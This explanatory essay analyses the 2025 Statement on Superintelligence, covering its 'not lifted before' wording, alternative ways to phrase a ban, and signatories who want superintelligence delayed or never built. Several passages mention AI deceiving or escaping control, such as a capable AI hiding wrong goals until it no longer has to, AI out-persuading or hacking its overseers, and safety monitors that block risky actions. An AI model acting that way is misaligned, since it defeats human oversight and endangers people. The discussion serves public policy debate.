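# The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence: a conditional ban signed by people who disagree on whether it should ever end

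## The 2025 statement and what its wording commits a signatory to

The *Statement on Superintelligence* is a one-sentence open letter that calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any person. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that has campaigned on the risks of powerful technologies since 2014, published it on 22 October 2025. Signatories call for a prohibition that is "not lifted before" two conditions are met. There must be a "broad scientific consensus" that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and there must be "strong public buy-in".

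In a short context paragraph above that sentence, the institute describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", and notes that many leading companies aim to build it within the coming decade. It then lists feared harms, from economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties to human extinction. The paragraph ends with the statement's purpose, which is to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures "oppose a rush to superintelligence". Common knowledge means that people not only hold a view but also know that others hold it, and know that the others know this too.

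The signatories disagree on whether the ban should ever end. Those who take a "not yet" position want to ban superintelligence now and permit it once certain conditions hold, while those who take a "never" position would keep the ban even then. Both groups could sign the same sentence because of how the institute worded it. It is disputed whether this makes the coalition stronger or leads to a later quarrel, and the answer depends partly on what a signatory has agreed to.

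### The signatories

More than 700 people had signed by the day of the launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell alongside Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Barack Obama. It also lists a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, a former president of Ireland, two evangelical leaders, the Pope's adviser on AI, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and five Nobel laureates. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

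CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now* described the presence of Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck as an attempt by the organisers to reach Trump's political base while the White House was trying to reduce limits on AI. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told CBS that he had also written to the chief executives of all the major American AI developers but did not expect them to sign.

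Most of the signatures came quickly. The Future of Life Institute counted almost 65,000 by the end of October 2025, and in July 2026 the statement's own site showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a copy of the petition run by the campaign group Ekō. Other pages on the institute's website give conflicting dates and a different count. The press release is now dated 27 March 2026, while a list of related letters on the page for the institute's older letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), gives the statement 134,015 signatories and a date of 22 September 2025. News reports settle the date, since Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) appeared in the early hours of 22 October. The count has no such outside confirmation, but 71,390 is the safer figure because it comes from the site that collects the signatures.

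### Two earlier statements

The 2025 text had two predecessors, both from the spring of 2023. In March, the same institute published a letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not do so quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium, meaning a suspension presented as temporary. The letter drew more than 31,000 signatures, but none of the major AI companies heeded it, according to CBS News.

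Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single 22-word sentence that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. It too aimed to create common knowledge. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) pointed out that many of the new signatories had not signed the pause letter. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that the earlier text lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The new statement had hardly any nuance and made no demands, so a company could sign it and still train a larger model without contradicting itself.

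The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, placed the 2025 statement between the extinction statement and the pause letter. Unlike the extinction statement, it asks for a definite measure, a prohibition. But the prohibition covers a technology that does not yet exist, so it would not stop work on ordinary AI systems, whereas the pause letter would have interrupted projects under way.

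### What "not lifted before" means

A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome cannot happen without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the outcome. For example, where the minimum driving age is seventeen, being at least seventeen is necessary for a licence but not sufficient, because the applicant must also pass a test.

"Not lifted before" works like the age limit. Write *L* for "the ban ends", *S* for "there is scientific consensus on safety" and *P* for "there is strong public buy-in". The signatories then assert

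*L* → (*S* and *P*),

or, in words, that the ban ends only if both conditions hold. The same claim turned round is that if either condition is missing, the ban stays. The converse, (*S* and *P*) → *L*, would make the two conditions sufficient. It is a separate claim, it does not follow from the one above, and it is not in the text.

With two conditions there are four possible situations:

| Scientific consensus on safety? | Strong public buy-in? | The statement | "Not yet" position | "Never" position |
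|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Ban stays | Ban stays | Ban stays |
| Yes | No | Ban stays | Ban stays | Ban stays |
| No | Yes | Ban stays | Ban stays | Ban stays |
| Yes | Yes | No instruction | Ban may end | Ban stays |

The two camps disagree only about what should happen once both conditions are met, and the statement contains no instruction for that case. The sentence has a single meaning that both camps can accept in full, so it is not quite ambiguous.

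Signing still commits people to something, and for some that commitment is uncomfortable. An engineer who cares only about safety, and would go ahead once the technical problem was solved, has agreed to let public opposition block the project. Signing also commits a populist who would leave the matter to the voters to accept that a majority is not enough while scientists remain unconvinced. The text sets only minimum conditions, so someone who also wants a verified treaty between the United States and China can consistently sign it. "Not yet" therefore covers a range of views, and the table shows only the simplest, in which the two listed conditions are enough.

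Two smaller features of the wording slightly favour "not yet". The phrase "will be done" suggests that development will eventually happen, whereas "could be done" would have been more neutral. But the phrase describes what scientists would have to agree on, so a signatory does not assert it. The word "before" also fixes only the earliest moment at which the ban may end. If a consensus formed and then collapsed, a literal reader could argue that the requirement had already been met. The table leaves out this complication and covers only whether the conditions hold on the day somebody proposes to lift the ban.

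### Why readers hear a promise to lift the ban

Many readers infer from the sentence that governments should lift the ban once both conditions hold, though the wording doesn't include this. Such inferences are common, and linguists have studied them for half a century.

In 1971, Michael Geis and Arnold Zwicky described how hearers tend to take "if" to mean "if and only if", a pattern they called conditional perfection. Their best-known example, which *Conditional Strengthening* (von Fintel, 2001) takes as a starting point, is the offer "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars." Strictly, the offer does not rule out giving five dollars to a child who doesn't mow, but hearers tend to conclude that without mowing there is no money. Geis and Zwicky called this conclusion an invited inference.

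The statement has no "if" in it, so applying this work to it takes an extra step. A reader can recast the sentence as "if either condition is missing, the ban stays". Perfecting that conditional gives "if neither is missing, the ban ends", which is not in the statement.

The usual explanation draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers in a cooperative exchange give as much information as the exchange requires. Hearers therefore assume that if there were another way to earn the five dollars, the speaker would have mentioned it. Von Fintel discusses a case from Benoît de Cornulier that is closer to an open letter, in which a notice allows passengers to use a seat if they are disabled or over 70. Passengers cannot ask a notice follow-up questions, so they assume that its list is complete. The statement is brief and final, with numbered conditions, and readers have the same reason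 to think that nothing is missing from it.

But von Fintel does not think that perfection is routine. The child might ask whether cleaning out the garage would also earn five dollars, and the parent might say yes. Hearers can reliably conclude only that the child won't get the money unconditionally. They infer the full "if and only if" mainly when the sentence answers a question that calls for a complete list. The statement therefore invites the full inference if it is read as an answer to "When may the ban end?", but not if it is read as an answer to "Should companies be racing to build this?" The context paragraph opposes a "rush", which suggests that the organisers had the second question in mind.

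Even under the weaker inference, a hearer told that "if either condition is missing, the ban stays" concludes that the speaker would not want the ban to stay in every circumstance. A "never" advocate wants the ban to stay regardless, so one who offered the sentence alone as a full account of their view would mislead people.

Signing a conditional ban does not imply that a "never" signatory rejects a permanent one, because of a proviso that John Stuart Mill noticed in the nineteenth century, in a passage that von Fintel quotes. If I say that I saw some of your children today, you may infer that I did not see them all, but only if you suppose that I knew whether they were all there. Similarly, a reader can infer "they reject a permanent ban" from "they did not demand a permanent ban" only if the signatories have a settled opinion on the point. The tens of thousands of signatories share no such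 opinion. A careful reader may conclude that they do not jointly demand permanence, but cannot tell what any one of them would do in the fourth case.

Krifka argues in *Before and After without Coercion* that "A before B" conversationally implies, but does not strictly mean, that B will happen later. The statement's phrase "not lifted before there is consensus" therefore suggests that consensus will eventually come. A speaker can cancel that suggestion without contradiction by adding that there may never be a consensus.

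"Until", at least in some of its uses, implies a change that "before" does not. *Liminal Until* (Condoravdi and Francez, 2018) compares pairs of sentences that differ only in this word. One can say that few people managed to leave before Hungary closed its border, and then add that no one left afterwards. If "until" replaces "before", the addition sounds wrong, because "until" implies that something changed when the border closed.

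How strongly "until" implies an end depends on the verb used with it. In *Punctual Until as a Scalar NPI*, Condoravdi contrasts "He wasn't there until six", after which a speaker can add that he may never have turned up, with "He didn't come until six", after which the same addition sounds wrong. The first sentence describes a state, which can continue after six. The second describes an event, and "not until" implies that the event took place. On this analysis, because lifting a ban is also an event, "not lifted until" would have implied that the ban was going to be lifted, and someone who wanted it never to end could hardly have signed. "A prohibition until there is consensus" describes a state, so it suggests an end without strictly implying one, and a speaker can still add that the prohibition should continue afterwards.

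### From "not before" to "until"

Hardin opened the institute's press release with a call for prohibition "until the technology is reliably safe and controllable", and quoted the statement's exact text only further down. Besides changing the conjunction to "until", the paraphrase made safety itself the condition, whereas the statement asks for a scientific consensus about safety. The release also lowered the threshold for superintelligence from "essentially all" cognitive tasks to "most", so a ban would begin to apply earlier.

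The release blurred the two positions further when it described the accompanying opinion poll. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that 30% of American adults thought superhuman AI should never be developed and another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that it was safe and controllable. The release grouped all 64% under "until".

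Much of the press followed the press release in presenting the ban as temporary. AFP attributed the opening of the release, including the word "until", to the open letter itself. Bloomberg Law, Transformer and The Independent used "until" in their own summaries, with The Independent writing that the ban would last "until two conditions are met". CBS News quoted the statement accurately but put "ban, for now" in the headline, and thezvi, who had signed, also used "For Now" in a title. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter called the proposal a moratorium. The policy analyst Dean Ball, a critic of the proposal, also treated it as temporary when he criticized an "until proven safe" clause in an exchange that thezvi quotes.

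A few readers interpreted the statement differently. Broadband Breakfast's *Prince Harry, Meghan Join Call for Ban on Development of AI 'Superintelligence'* described a ban "unless some conditions are met", which is closer to the statement's wording because "unless" does not suggest that the conditions will be met. In a comment that the institute circulated with the launch, Stuart Russell denied that the statement was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and called it a demand for adequate safety measures. A commenter under thezvi's post read the two conditions as an excuse to suppress AI "more or less forever", arguing that no technology from fire to the mobile phone had ever met them.

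The few articles considered here lean heavily towards presenting the statement as a "not yet" demand, as its organiser did, though they are too small a sample to show how readers understood it. This is a disadvantage for signatories who think superintelligence should never be built, because their names are on a text that was publicly presented as the "not yet" position.

### Other ways to word a ban

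Drafters who want to stop something can choose from several standard wordings. These differ in what happens if no one acts, and so in who has to act to change that outcome.

| Wording | If nobody acts | Who must act to change that |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term ("for six months") | The ban ends on the date | People who want it to continue |
| "Until" the conditions hold | The ban ends when they hold | People who want to keep it after that |
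| "Unless and until" the conditions hold | The ban continues, perhaps for ever, while any condition is missing | People who want to build, who must show that the conditions hold |
| "Not lifted before" the conditions hold | The ban continues, even after they hold | People who want to build, who need the conditions and then a decision to lift |
| "With a view to abolishing" | The temporary ban continues, with a permanent one as the declared aim | Abolitionists, to make it permanent; their opponents, to drop the aim |
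| Permanent ban | The ban continues | People who want to build, who need a repeal |

The pause letter shows the weakness of a fixed term. It called for a pause of "at least" six months, which left room for more, but the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) described it as a pause "for 6 months". A laboratory that stopped for six months and then resumed would have done what the letter asked. The letter did include a lifting condition of sorts, that powerful systems should be developed "only once we are confident" of their effects, but it never tied the length of the pause to that condition.

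"Unless and until" keeps the condition without suggesting that it will be met. Jon Wolfsthal, a former US National Security Council official, used a version of the phrase when he commented on the statement, saying that "until and unless" developers and their funders know that such a technology cannot escape human control, "it must not be unleashed". Someone who wants the ban never to end may find this easier to say than plain "until", but it still seems to permit release once the developers know that.

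Unlike the statement, a text with the phrase "with a view to abolishing" names its final aim. The United Nations General Assembly used the phrase in 2007, when it called on states that still had the death penalty to establish a moratorium on executions with a view to abolishing the death penalty. A government can support such a text without abolishing anything yet, but if it hopes to resume executions later, it has to explain why it voted for the opposite aim. In the superintelligence statement, the phrase would have suited the "never" camp and driven away much of the "not yet" camp.

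The phrase "not lifted before" makes the prohibition closer to a permanent ban than its reputation as a "for now" measure suggests, because someone has to lift it. Even with a scientific consensus and an enthusiastic public, the prohibition would remain in force until a government or some other authority decided to end it, and the statement does not name that authority. If the statement used "until" instead, the ban would end once the conditions were met, and people would argue about whether they had been.

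In most countries a legislature can repeal a ban that an earlier one declared permanent, usually by an ordinary majority. Putting the ban in a constitution or a treaty makes it harder to undo, since an amendment may need a supermajority and a state may have to give notice before it withdraws, but seldom makes it irreversible. A legislature can also repeal a conditional ban before its conditions are met. If a parliament enacted the statement word for word, a later parliament could repeal it with neither scientific consensus nor public support. The wording would mainly affect the argument for repeal. People who thought a conditional ban's conditions had been met could argue that its authors had allowed for repeal at that point, while those who wanted to repeal a permanent ban would have to argue that its authors had been wrong or that the world had changed in a way they had not foreseen.

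## Signatories who would lift the ban once superintelligence is safe

Several of the statement's most prominent signatories do want the prohibition to end once superintelligence is safe, as the press coverage suggested. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped to found modern deep learning, put this most plainly in a comment that Hardin placed near the top of the institute's press release. Bengio described what people must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence". He said that scientists must work out how to design systems that cannot harm people, whether through their own goals or at a malicious user's command, and that the public needs a much stronger say. These two requirements roughly match the statement's two conditions, but Bengio presents them as steps towards building the technology.

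Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI, regards the statement as a safety requirement, not a ban, for a technology whose own developers think it could well cause human extinction. Six weeks after the launch, the host of the podcast The Diary Of A CEO asked him in *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025) whether he would press a button that stopped all progress in AI. "Not yet," said Russell, who thought there was still a decent chance of guaranteeing safety. The button would have stopped ordinary AI too, so his answer doesn't show what he would do about superintelligence alone. But he also said that humanity would find it "extraordinarily difficult" to refrain from building AI with general, human-level intelligence. He considers such AI virtually certain to arrive unless humanity does refrain or something like a nuclear war prevents it.

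Jon Wolfsthal's "until and unless" condition depends on what developers and funders know, while the statement requires agreement among scientists. His condition also rules out only unleashing the technology, so it might allow a company to build it and keep it contained. He wants people to enjoy the benefits of advanced AI and sees responsible development as the way to get them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, signed because he found the statement "basically common sense". He guessed that the safety condition was a compromise meant to appeal to people like the critic Dean Ball. *AI 2040*, which the group published in July 2026, presents his own plan as a detailed scenario, offered as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead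 of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) quoted the group's hope that companies in several countries would be "scaling slowly and safely towards superintelligence".

### How safe is safe enough

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe. He would wait until the risk of everyone dying, or of humanity losing control of its future, is "very low. Not zero, but far lower than it is now". He argues that people treat most other dangers this way, reducing the risk to an acceptable level and then going ahead, because not building something also has large downsides.

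According to the journalist Koch, Russell argues that developers should have to show, before deploying a system, that the risk of losing control of it is below a strict numerical threshold. People accept a one-in-a-million chance per year of a nuclear meltdown. For human extinction, they might accept one in 100 million, comparable to the risk from an asteroid. Some chief executives of AI companies put the actual risk closer to one in ten, which would be ten million times too high.

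In the spring of 2026, Bengio told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that the safety needed near superintelligence is "99.999% basically". That allows one failure in 100,000, a thousand times as many as Russell's one in 100 million, but Bengio was speaking only of an AI deceiving people and Russell of extinction. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, thought 99% might be enough, because AI would also reduce other risks.

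In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo recommends a plan because he thinks every alternative is worse. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt it. That figure covers the whole course of the plan, so the risk on the day regulators approved a superintelligence could be much lower. Even so, Russell's threshold would rule out a risk anywhere near 15%.

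These signatories all endorsed a statement requiring that superintelligence be done "safely", but they could still disagree about whether that condition had been met. Part of the disagreement would be about facts, such as how likely a given system is to escape control. The rest would be about how much risk is tolerable, which scientists have no special authority to decide. Bengio accepts this for his own design, in which a safety check blocks any action whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold. He calls the threshold "a normative choice" that society has to make.

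### Why they want the ban to end

Russell models his proposal on the licensing of dangerous technologies. In a talk titled *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he compared the usual efforts to make AI safe to receiving an alien spaceship and then trying to make its contents harmless. He wants engineers to build systems that are safe by construction, as in aviation and nuclear power. According to AInauten, a German AI news site, his column in The Guardian called for licensing the most advanced AI before companies build and release it. The comparison with aviation explains why he resists the word "ban", since people don't call the requirement to certify airliners a prohibition on flying.

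Licensing usually works, however, because developers can build and test a product before they seek approval. A drug company runs clinical trials, and an aircraft maker flies prototypes. The statement would prohibit development itself, so the evidence for safety would have to come from theory and from weaker systems. Nuclear power is the closest comparison, since an American utility needs permission before it starts building a reactor. But reactor designers could learn from earlier reactors, including some that failed. Kokotajlo fears that developers could not learn this way with superintelligence, because a capable AI with the wrong goals might hide them until it no longer had to.

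These signatories also want the ban to end because of AI's potential benefits. Bengio thinks advances in AI could "unlock solutions to major global challenges". Russell told the US Senate in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) that he was motivated by AI's potential to extend the benefits of civilisation to all of humanity. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, adding that people who want abundance from AI have to avoid its risks first.

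It is less clear that this requires superintelligence. In Kokotajlo's plan, governments halt progress in the mid-2030s at AI systems roughly as good as the best human experts. The economy then grows so fast that countries agree to cap growth at one doubling a year. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, suggests in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that a cure for cancer could come by 2035, five years before superintelligence. Kokotajlo calls this level of AI a "sweet spot" that offers many of the benefits without much of the risk.

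The statement would arguably permit those systems, since they match the best people but do not significantly outperform them. A strict reader might object that a billion such experts, thinking a hundred times faster than humans, amount to a superintelligence. If that objection is wrong, these signatories can get most of what they hope for in medicine and science while the ban is in force.

A stronger reason for planning an end is that a ban may be impossible to keep for ever. Alexander gives several grounds for this:

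- International agreements break down. The nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades before the last of them expired in 2026, and by his account the 2015 deal over Iran's nuclear programme barely survived two years.
- Governments can cheat. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find about 98.5% of the world's existing AI chips. A state that hid the other 1.5% might need somewhat more than a decade to reach a dangerous system.
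- Chips and algorithms improve every year. Once a university-sized computer can train a dangerous AI, inspectors can no longer tell who is doing it, and stopping the improvement could take authoritarian measures.

He adds that other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, build up while the world waits for an AI that could help prevent them. He expects that after "decades and not centuries", the risk of waiting will exceed the risk of going ahead.

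Kokotajlo makes a similar argument against what he calls Plan S, in which governments shut down AI development altogether. He thinks the shutdown probably wouldn't last, and that a secret project would eventually overtake everyone who had stopped. But he said he might switch to advocating something like Plan S if a shutdown turned out to be more feasible and more stable than his own plan. Some support for eventually lifting the ban therefore depends on a guess about how long governments can cooperate, and a durable treaty would weaken that support.

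### A few years or several decades

Bengio treats safety as an engineering problem that is close to being solved. He told Fortune (2026) in January that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because his research pointed to a technical fix. LawZero, the non-profit he set up in 2025, is trying to build what he calls Scientist AI.

Current language models learn to imitate what people write, and further training rewards them for pleasing users or achieving goals. Bengio thinks both stages can give a model hidden aims. His system would learn from much the same text, but with labels that separate "somebody said this" from "this is true". Only a small set of verified items, such as mathematical proofs and the outputs of computer programs, would get the second label. The system would then learn to estimate how likely any statement is to be true, including statements about why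 people say what they say. It would make these estimates without preferring any outcome, as a weather model does.

Engineers could first use this predictor to check the actions of other AI systems and block those likely to cause harm. Later they could ask it which actions would achieve a goal safely, turning it into an agent. Bengio says his mathematics makes it vanishingly unlikely that such an AI would do serious harm of its own accord. In the interview he said the path is not "something that's going to take a decade", although he expected the full agent to need "more years than months".

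When Bengio said this, he had not yet published the mathematics. The guarantee also holds only for a model trained from scratch, which would cost far more than the roughly $35 million LawZero had raised from donors. Even if it works, the guarantee would not stop people from using an obedient AI to seize power, which he now considers a more likely catastrophe than losing control of AI. He therefore wants a treaty under which countries develop advanced AI safely, do not use it to dominate one another, and share the benefits. He also wants independent scientists to confirm that a system is safe. These conditions are stricter than the statement's, although Bengio may be the most optimistic of the five about the engineering.

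None of the five gives a date several decades away, but Kokotajlo comes closest to expecting a wait that long. His scenario allows about ten years, but he told 80,000 Hours that he was "not even sure a decade would be enough", and he thought it probably wouldn't be with only human researchers. The plan relies on large numbers of expert-level AI systems to do most of the safety research, and if they fail, the pause can continue indefinitely. Alexander worries about delay but would wait until 2100 if trustworthy AI systems advised it, because by then those systems would be guarding against war and broken treaties. Russell's threshold has no timetable, so it could also mean a long wait.

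People who expect a solution soon and people who expect a long wait would count different outcomes as failures of the same ban. If Bengio is right about the timing, a ban would have failed if it prevented a safe design from being finished, or if it was still in force twenty years after scientists had accepted one. He says that his agent would need about as much computing power as the most advanced current models, so a law that stopped every training run of that size would also stop the safe approach.

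Someone who expects it to take decades to make superintelligence safe has more reason to fear a ban ending early. Researchers might reach a mistaken consensus that superintelligence is safe if the system they tested hid its aims. The agreement might also collapse before anyone had solved the problem. Kokotajlo points out that a collapse could leave the world worse off, because companies would resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. His plan therefore includes ways to destroy the data centres built during the pause. On this view, a ban can also fail if governments keep it for fifty years and nobody does the safety research.

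### Whether the text promises them an end

Because the statement sets only minimum conditions, a signatory who considers them sufficient has no promise from the others that the ban would end once those conditions were met. The text also doesn't set a date for a review or require anybody to respond to a request to lift the ban. Under a licensing system, by contrast, a company that wants to operate a reactor applies to a named regulator, under published criteria, and can usually challenge a refusal in court. Russell's comment describes a law that a legislature could base on the statement, but his signature does not guarantee that such a law would be passed.

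The second condition, public consent, further weakens his position. Aviation regulators judge a new airliner on its safety, not on whether the public wants it. Russell and Wolfsthal did not mention public consent in their comments, though they signed a text that requires it. Signatories who never want superintelligence could spend years encouraging public opposition without breaking any commitment. Kokotajlo, however, seems to welcome the requirement. When explaining why he signed, he recalled hearing at OpenAI that the company needed to "sell the public on AGI", or people would not let it be built.

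Any assurance these signatories have that the ban would be lifted comes from outside the statement. Russell says that a chief executive who tried to leave the race would be replaced, because investors want the returns. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, the same investors would press hard for permission to build it, and so would governments that wanted growth or feared a rival. Under that pressure, a ban seems more likely to end too early than too late. Bengio says that even a 1% chance of disaster is unacceptable, so for him a few unnecessary years of prohibition would be a much smaller mistake than lifting the ban too early. A signatory who wanted a firmer promise would have to seek it when a legislature turned the statement into law, by insisting on a review date and a named authority with the power to lift the ban.

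## Signatories who want superintelligence never to be built

Several other prominent signatories object to superintelligence itself, not only to the speed at which companies are pursuing it. None of those Hardin quotes in the press release uses the word "never", so readers have to infer their position from the reasons they give. A sound scientific consensus on safety would answer the objection that nobody knows how to control such a machine, but other objections would still apply after both of the statement's conditions had been met.

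### Moore, Fry and Harari

Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader whom Transformer describes as one of Donald Trump's earliest supporters, wants companies to develop powerful AI tools quickly. He opposes "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". Scientists could in principle remove that objection by learning to control such machines, but he also calls creating superintelligent machines "immoral" and "completely unnecessary". If creating them is wrong in itself, neither a proof of safety nor a popular vote would make it right. He may mean only that exposing people to such a danger is immoral, in which case the moral objection would no longer apply once the danger was gone. His comment contains no theological argument that would settle which he means.

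The British actor Stephen Fry called superintelligence "a frontier too far" and said that "by definition" it would result in a power "that we could neither understand nor control". If that is true by definition, research cannot change it. But the statement defines superintelligence only by its performance, and loss of control follows from that only if people cannot control anything that outthinks them. Yet company boards dismiss managers who know the business better than they do, and anyone can switch off a chess program that beats every grandmaster.

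However, those managers and programs are not better than their overseers at everything. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI security researcher who also signed, wrote in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that a superintelligence could also outthink people in persuasion, hacking and politics, which are among the skills they would need to keep it in check. This makes Fry's premise more plausible as a prediction about machines, but it doesn't make the premise true by definition.

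The historian Yuval Noah Harari expects superintelligence to "break the very operating system of human civilization", and he too calls it "completely unnecessary". His worry seems to extend beyond losing control of a machine. An obedient superintelligence could still take over most of the work of governing, teaching and making laws, and he might well count that as the break he fears. Whether the statement's first condition covers such a change depends on the meaning of "safely". Scientists could agree that a system was safe from accidents and misuse without addressing Harari's objection. The condition would address it if "safely" also covered the survival of human institutions, but it would then be much harder to meet.

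### Why "unnecessary" can amount to "never"

Moore, Fry and Harari all contrast superintelligence with AI tools that could bring the benefits without the danger. The institute made the same contrast in its own part of the release, so the three signatories' similar wording may come partly from the campaign.

The argument is easier to assess with symbols. Suppose that superintelligence would bring an extra benefit *b*, beyond everything that controllable tools can deliver, and that it carries a probability *p* of a disaster that would cost *d*. On a simple weighing of costs and benefits, it is worth building only if

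*b* > *p* × *d*.

Safety research lowers *p*, so someone who thinks *b* is large can expect *p* to become small enough one day. But a signatory who considers superintelligence completely unnecessary, and so thinks *b* is zero, cannot accept even the very low risk at which Mowshowitz would go ahead. That signatory can therefore oppose superintelligence permanently without believing that control is impossible.

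Setting *b* at zero is a bold claim, though, about a technology that nobody has seen. Scott Alexander, for instance, would include in *b* the help superintelligence could give against other dangers, such as nuclear war. Experience could also change the estimate. If specialised tools had failed to cure the major cancers after thirty years, superintelligence would look more necessary than it does now. A "never" based on this argument is therefore less firm than one based on a moral or religious objection.

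### Signing a conditional ban in good faith

A "never" advocate can honestly sign a text that names lifting conditions, and there are at least three ways to justify doing so.

A signatory who wants superintelligence never to be built may be sure that scientists will never agree it can be built safely. To that signatory, the conditional ban is already permanent. Fry could have signed for this reason.

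Roman Yampolskiy, one of the earliest researchers in AI safety, defends this belief at length. He is not among the signatories named in the institute's release, so his work shows only what a signatory might think. He told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that it took him almost a decade to realise he was not going to control "god-like super machines". The description of the episode, *Don't Build Gods*, calls safe general superintelligence a mathematical impossibility. According to the notes to another interview, published by The Singju Post (2026), he wants developers to turn to narrow AI, systems built for particular tasks.

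The Scientific American opinion piece *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* summarises a 2022 paper by Yampolskiy. People cannot explain how present AI systems work or predict what they will do, even though these systems fall far short of superintelligence. Control depends on being able to do both, and both become harder as AI becomes more capable, so the piece concludes that there is no hope of controlling it.

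The weak step in Yampolskiy's argument is the move from present systems to all possible ones. Engineers cannot explain today's models, which is good evidence that control is difficult, but a proof that it is impossible would have to cover every possible design. Rice's theorem, a general result of this kind from the early 1950s, implies that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. But engineers need to verify only the program they intend to run, and they have managed this for some compilers and operating-system kernels by designing them with a proof in mind. Bengio hopes to do something similar for AI. Yampolskiy's argument does not rule this out for a superintelligence, although nobody has shown that it can work.

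Even if he is right, a signatory who relies on his argument has to trust scientists never to reach a mistaken consensus, because if they did, the text would no longer rule out lifting the ban.

Someone who wants superintelligence never to be built could also sign because they expect the public to refuse it. A lasting majority against superintelligence would keep the ban in force whatever scientists said. Dastin reported in *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* that the ban would last until the public "demands" the technology, which sounds even harder to meet than the statement's actual condition of public buy-in.

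On launch day, Max Tegmark encouraged the expectation that the public would refuse superintelligence. "Almost nobody wants this," he said in Glenn Beck's radio interview *Is Silicon Valley creating our cyborg replacements?!*, citing the institute's finding that fewer than 5% of Americans want a race to superintelligence. But people can oppose a race and still accept a slow and careful project, and only 30% in the institute's poll said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Opinion also shifts, as it did on in vitro fertilisation, which many people opposed before the first birth in 1978 and most later accepted. A signatory who counts on the public to refuse, and who believes that the public ought to decide, would have to accept superintelligence if the public approved it.

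People can also sign because they see a conditional ban as a first step. One commenter on Mowshowitz's post reported signing despite wanting a wider ban that also covered AI that merely matches human abilities. The commenter argued that anyone with such a system could make it superhuman by adding hardware to speed it up or run more copies. Another reader also wanted the wider ban but thought that it did not yet have enough support and that this statement had a narrower purpose. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supported the statement, although he would have worded it differently.

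These three did not say they wanted a longer ban, but someone who does can reason the same way, signing now and later pressing for a permanent ban, such as the one Bernie Sanders announced in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). This is honest as long as the signatory doesn't present the statement as their whole view.

Someone who predicts that scientists will never agree, or that the public will always refuse, may not have decided what should happen if that prediction is wrong. Fry may have no opinion about a superintelligence that people could understand and control, because he considers the idea a contradiction. But anyone who thinks creating superintelligence is wrong in itself has already answered the question the statement leaves open.

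Why these signatories signed also affects when they would start to argue with the "not yet" camp. Those who wanted a first step can start campaigning for a permanent ban the day after signing. Those who believe superintelligence can't be controlled have little to argue about until scientists seem close to agreeing that it can, and those who rely on public opposition have no cause for alarm until public opinion shifts.

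### Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck

Bannon and Beck use some of the strongest language of any signatories, but neither has clearly asked for a permanent ban on superintelligence. When the statement came out, Dastin reported for Reuters that both men had signed, according to the organisers, and that neither had immediately answered a request for comment. Beck confirmed on air the same day that he had signed. Bannon's name appears in the institute's release and in the AFP report carried by SpaceDaily. He also spoke at an event the institute organised in Washington in September 2026, so it is unlikely that the institute had listed him by mistake.

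Bannon's objections are partly religious. In Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion*, based on an interview he gave around the end of 2025, he says that "we are summoning the demon". Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025) attributes the phrase to Elon Musk, who used it in 2014. Bannon counts Musk among the "four horsemen of the apocalypse". He told Blaze that the Holy Spirit makes people in the image of God and that "now this is man doing it". His interviewer, Jon Stokes, understood him to consider the project blasphemous, an objection that safety research would not resolve.

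Bannon's other main objection is populist. He asked whether the "tech bros" or the American people were going to "run the deal", which makes public consent the condition that matters most. His religious and populist objections both support a ban as long as the public opposes superintelligence. If Americans ever voted for a superintelligence that scientists considered safe, he would have to choose between the people's right to decide and his belief that nobody should play God, but the statement doesn't require him to make that choice in advance.

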